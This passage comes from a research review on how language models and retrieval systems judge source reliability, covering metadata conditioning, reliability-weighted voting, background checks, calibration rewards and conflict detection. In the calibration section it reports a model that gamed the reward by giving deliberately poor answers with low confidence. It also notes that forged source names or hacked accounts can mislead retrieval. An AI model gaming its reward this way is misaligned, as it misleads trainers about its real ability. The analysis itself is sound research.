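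Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on real web text labelled with real web addresses. Their method, MeCo, puts the website's domain name before each document for the first 90% of pretraining, then leaves it out for the last 10% so that the model also works without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% after ordinary pretraining. An ordinary model needed 50% more text to reach the same score.

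The gain didn't depend on what the names meant. Replacing each domain name with its own random string also gave 56.7%, and replacing it with a description of the document's topic gave 56.6%. A random string still identifies the website, so the model could have learned which sites were useful. Because topic descriptions don't identify the site, Gao and colleagues also consider it possible that the labels merely help the model organise the documents, without any judgement of quality.

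However, the names did matter when the model answered questions. Putting the address of a trivia website, factmonster.com, before questions on a common-sense test raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%. The address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, lowered it to 53.6%. The researchers also invented an address for each of the ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com, and average accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. This makes the model easier to steer, but it also means that an address can affect the model even when it has no track record of reliability.

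Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because pretraining is expensive. They also didn't study what happens to these effects when a developer trains the model further to become an assistant.

### Voting by reliability

Other methods leave the model as it is and assess its sources when it answers. Ordinary RAG selects documents by their relevance to the question, so a site full of false but relevant pages can dominate the input. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose RA-RAG, which first estimates how reliable each source is by comparing it with the others:

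1. A language model answers a set of test questions several times, each time using documents from only one source. It answers "I don't know" if the source has nothing relevant.
2. For each question, the sources vote on the answer. All votes count equally in the first round.
3. A source's estimated reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones.
4. The software converts these estimates into voting weights, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

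When a user asks a question, the software goes down the list from the most reliable source until it finds a few sources with relevant documents (four in the main tests). It then takes a weighted vote among their answers.

In one example, the question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would start. Two sources gave November 2018, one gave the correct date of November 2017, and three had no answer. A plain majority vote picked the wrong date. RA-RAG picked the right one because it had estimated the reliability of the correct source at 0.89 and that of the two wrong sources at 0.26 and 0.32.

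Hwang and colleagues built their test sources from a mixture of true and false documents, which let them set each source's real error rate. With 1,000 sources, consulting only four gave 76.8% correct answers, compared with 78.0% for consulting all of them, and reduced the text the model had to process by 99.1%. Accuracy fell to 68.9% when the four most reliable sources were chosen without checking whether they covered the topic.

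They also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were close to the share of claims that fact-checkers had rated true: 0.175 compared with 0.165 for one politician, 0.539 compared with 0.606 for another, and 0.660 compared with 0.738 for a social media account that posts breaking news. Recent news was harder to check because fewer other sources had covered it.

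### One good source against five poor ones

The result of a weighted vote can depend on how the software turns reliability into weights. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and answers yes, while five others are each right 60% of the time and answer no. If their errors are independent, the correct weight for a source of reliability *r* is log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), as in the first section. The first source gets log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The others get log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 each, or 2.03 together, so the answer should be yes.

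Starting from even odds, the probability of "yes" is only 54%, and a sixth source of the same quality supporting "no" would make "no" the better answer.

RA-RAG uses a simpler weight, *Nr* − 1, where *N* is the largest number of different answers the sources could give. With two possible answers, the good source gets 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 and the five others get 0.2 each, or 1.0 together, so the vote goes to "no". This weight is nearly proportional to the logarithm for sources that are little better than guessing, but it is too low for very good ones.

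The simpler weight does have an advantage when the reliability estimates are rough, because it never exceeds *N* − 1. The logarithmic weight more than doubles, from 2.20 to 4.60, as reliability rises from 90% to 99%. It grows without limit as reliability approaches 100%, so a source that happened to get every test question right would win every vote.

### Telling the model how credible a document is

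RA-RAG combines the answers outside the model. Hwang and colleagues also describe two methods that try to influence the model while it reads all the documents together. One is credibility-aware generation, developed by Pan and colleagues, in which the software marks each document in the prompt as high or low in credibility based on its source's reputation. Hwang and colleagues object that many sources have no known reputation and that a source's reputation can differ from its actual reliability. The method also works only if the model acts on the marks, and in Yang and colleagues' tests, putting a plain "Low" reliability label on false search results had little effect.

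CrAM, by Deng and colleagues, adjusts the model's attention according to each document's credibility. It lowers the weight *a*ₜ of a doubtful document's tokens in an attention head's weighted sum, so the model doesn't have to interpret or follow a label. But Hwang and colleagues point out that this method judges credibility from the model's own knowledge, even though people usually retrieve documents because that knowledge is incomplete.

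A third option is to describe a source in words. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) had GPT-3.5 search the web and write a short report on a website's owners, funding, known biases and failed fact-checks. GPT-4 then used a single web page to answer questions about controversial topics and known misinformation, with or without the report on the page's publisher. Eleven researchers compared the answers and preferred the one written with the report in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one written without it in 26. They also rated how misleading the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.57 with the report and 2.58 without it.

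The benefit is notable because the reports contained only 26.1% of the facts in reports by human reviewers, although the measure was strict enough that the human reports themselves scored 84.1% rather than 100%. The evidence that the reports improved readers' understanding is weaker. The researchers judged the answer with the report more informative in 69 comparisons and the other answer more informative in 56, a difference that could easily be chance.

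### Training agents to state their doubts

A user can also allow for a bad source if the agent gives an honest estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. *The Confidence Dichotomy* tested how tools affect these estimates in Qwen2.5-3B. On factual questions that the model got wrong both with and without search, its average stated confidence was 86% to 88% without search and 95% to 97% after it was trained to use search. On mathematics problems, training with a code interpreter instead lowered its confidence in wrong answers from 97% to between 87% and 89%.

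One suggested explanation is that a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. The comparison also involves two kinds of question, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. A model that assigns almost 90% confidence to its wrong answers is still badly overconfident.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward both correct answers and accurate confidence. Let *c* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *q* be the stated confidence. The first reward they tried was

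R = *c* − λ(*q* − *c*)².

If the model has a probability *p* of being right, it maximises this reward by stating *q* = *p*. But when λ = 1, a correct answer given with zero confidence earns nothing, and so does a wrong answer given with zero confidence. The model can therefore avoid any penalty by giving poor answers and admitting that they are poor. The alternative reward keeps the two cases apart:

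R = 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − *q*)²] if the answer is correct, and R = −β₂*q*² if it is wrong.

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. If β₁ = β₂, stating *q* = *p* is still the best policy. The second formula also gives the model much more reason to try hard questions. If the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly and reports 20%, its expected reward is 0.04 under the first formula with λ = 1, and 0.24 under the second with both βs set to 1.

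The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy | Calibration error | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 61.1% | 0.363 |
| First formula, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 65.2% | 0.221 |
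| First formula, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 67.7% | 0.281 |
| Second formula | 45.5% | 0.303 | 69.3% | 0.238 |

With λ = 1, the smaller model became well calibrated largely by giving wrong answers with low confidence. The larger model did not do this here, but its accuracy on another set of questions fell from 40.7% to 24.4%. The second formula improved calibration without this drop in accuracy, though an average gap of 0.303 is still large.

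All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters. The training also targets confidence in the final answer, not trust in each source. An agent could learn that its answers from search are right 60% of the time without learning which of two websites to believe.

### Conflicts and trust ratings

Showing a model where its sources disagree can also reduce overconfidence. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's answer into separate claims and checks each against every retrieved document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The model then receives these conflicts and answers again.

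On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82.60% to 85.03%. A prompt that only asked the model to consider the evidence carefully raised it to 83.87%. When the model also rated the trustworthiness of each document before answering again, accuracy reached 85.19%. Judging by the published counts, the test had just under 800 questions, so the ratings added about one correct answer.

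This is too little evidence to dismiss trust ratings, since Liu and colleagues tried them only in a brief side experiment on one model. It does suggest that asking a model to rate sources without giving it new information about them helps little. Without trust ratings, their conflict score treats all documents equally, which can mislead a model when most of them are bad. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it is illegal. It switched to the wrong answer after noting that several authoritative documents described chewing itself as illegal.

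### Who rates the sources?

All of these methods depend on a judgement of reliability, which can itself be wrong. Schlichtkrull concedes that a background report drawn from the web needs its own background check, and so on indefinitely. The checking has to stop at a source the user already trusts.

Human reviewers are one such stopping point, but they can't cover every source. Media Bias / Fact Check, the volunteer-run website that supplied Schlichtkrull's human reports, covers almost 7,000 media organisations, but it had reports on only 29 of the 40 sources in the experiments with human judges, and nine of those were incomplete or lacked crucial information. A coding agent is in a worse position, because nobody publishes ratings of the people who write README files and code comments.

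The agent can sometimes avoid the problem by checking a claim itself, for example by running the test on the stranger's fix. A record of such results would be better evidence than a reputation, but many claims can't be tested this way.

### Copies, subjects and forged labels

Cross-checking relies on sources making different mistakes. If three of five websites copy the same false articles, they will win the first round of RA-RAG's vote, and the procedure will rate them as the most reliable. Later rounds will give them even more weight. Schlichtkrull cites 2009 work by Dong and colleagues that identified this problem in earlier systems for estimating trust.

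Copying also changes the weighted vote above. If four of the five poor sources copied the fifth, all five should count as a single source with a weight of 0.405. The probability that the good source is right rises from 54% to 86%. The software therefore needs data on which sources copied which, as well as on how often each source is right.

A single score per source also hides differences between subjects. Schlichtkrull notes that a news outlet may be untrustworthy only on healthcare, or only in stories about one of its advertisers. In Chu and Huang's three-job example, the partner has a separate unknown ability level for each type of work, so doing well at one is no evidence about another.

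Keeping a separate record for each subject leaves fewer cases in each record. If a source is right 90% of the time, 200 test questions will measure its reliability to within about 4 percentage points. Dividing those questions among 20 subjects leaves ten for each, and the margin grows to about 19 points.

Records also go out of date. Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable account can suddenly start spreading falsehoods if someone hacks it, and RA-RAG wouldn't detect the change until its next update. If the system identifies sources by a name in the text, a forger can benefit from a trusted source's record just by using its name, as with the web page headed "Civil Registry".

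### Suspicion of everything

Making a model less likely to accept claims from bad sources can also do the same for good ones, as Pradhan and Goley's checklist did with some models. A test that contains only false claims will give a high score to a model that rejects claims regardless of their source.

Researchers can detect this by including reliable sources and measuring how much the model gains from them. They should also account for the cost of checking. Chu and Huang's scenarios on when to check included 42 in which a test was worth buying and 32 in which it wasn't. Without those 32, Sonnet's habit of buying tests would have looked like good judgement.
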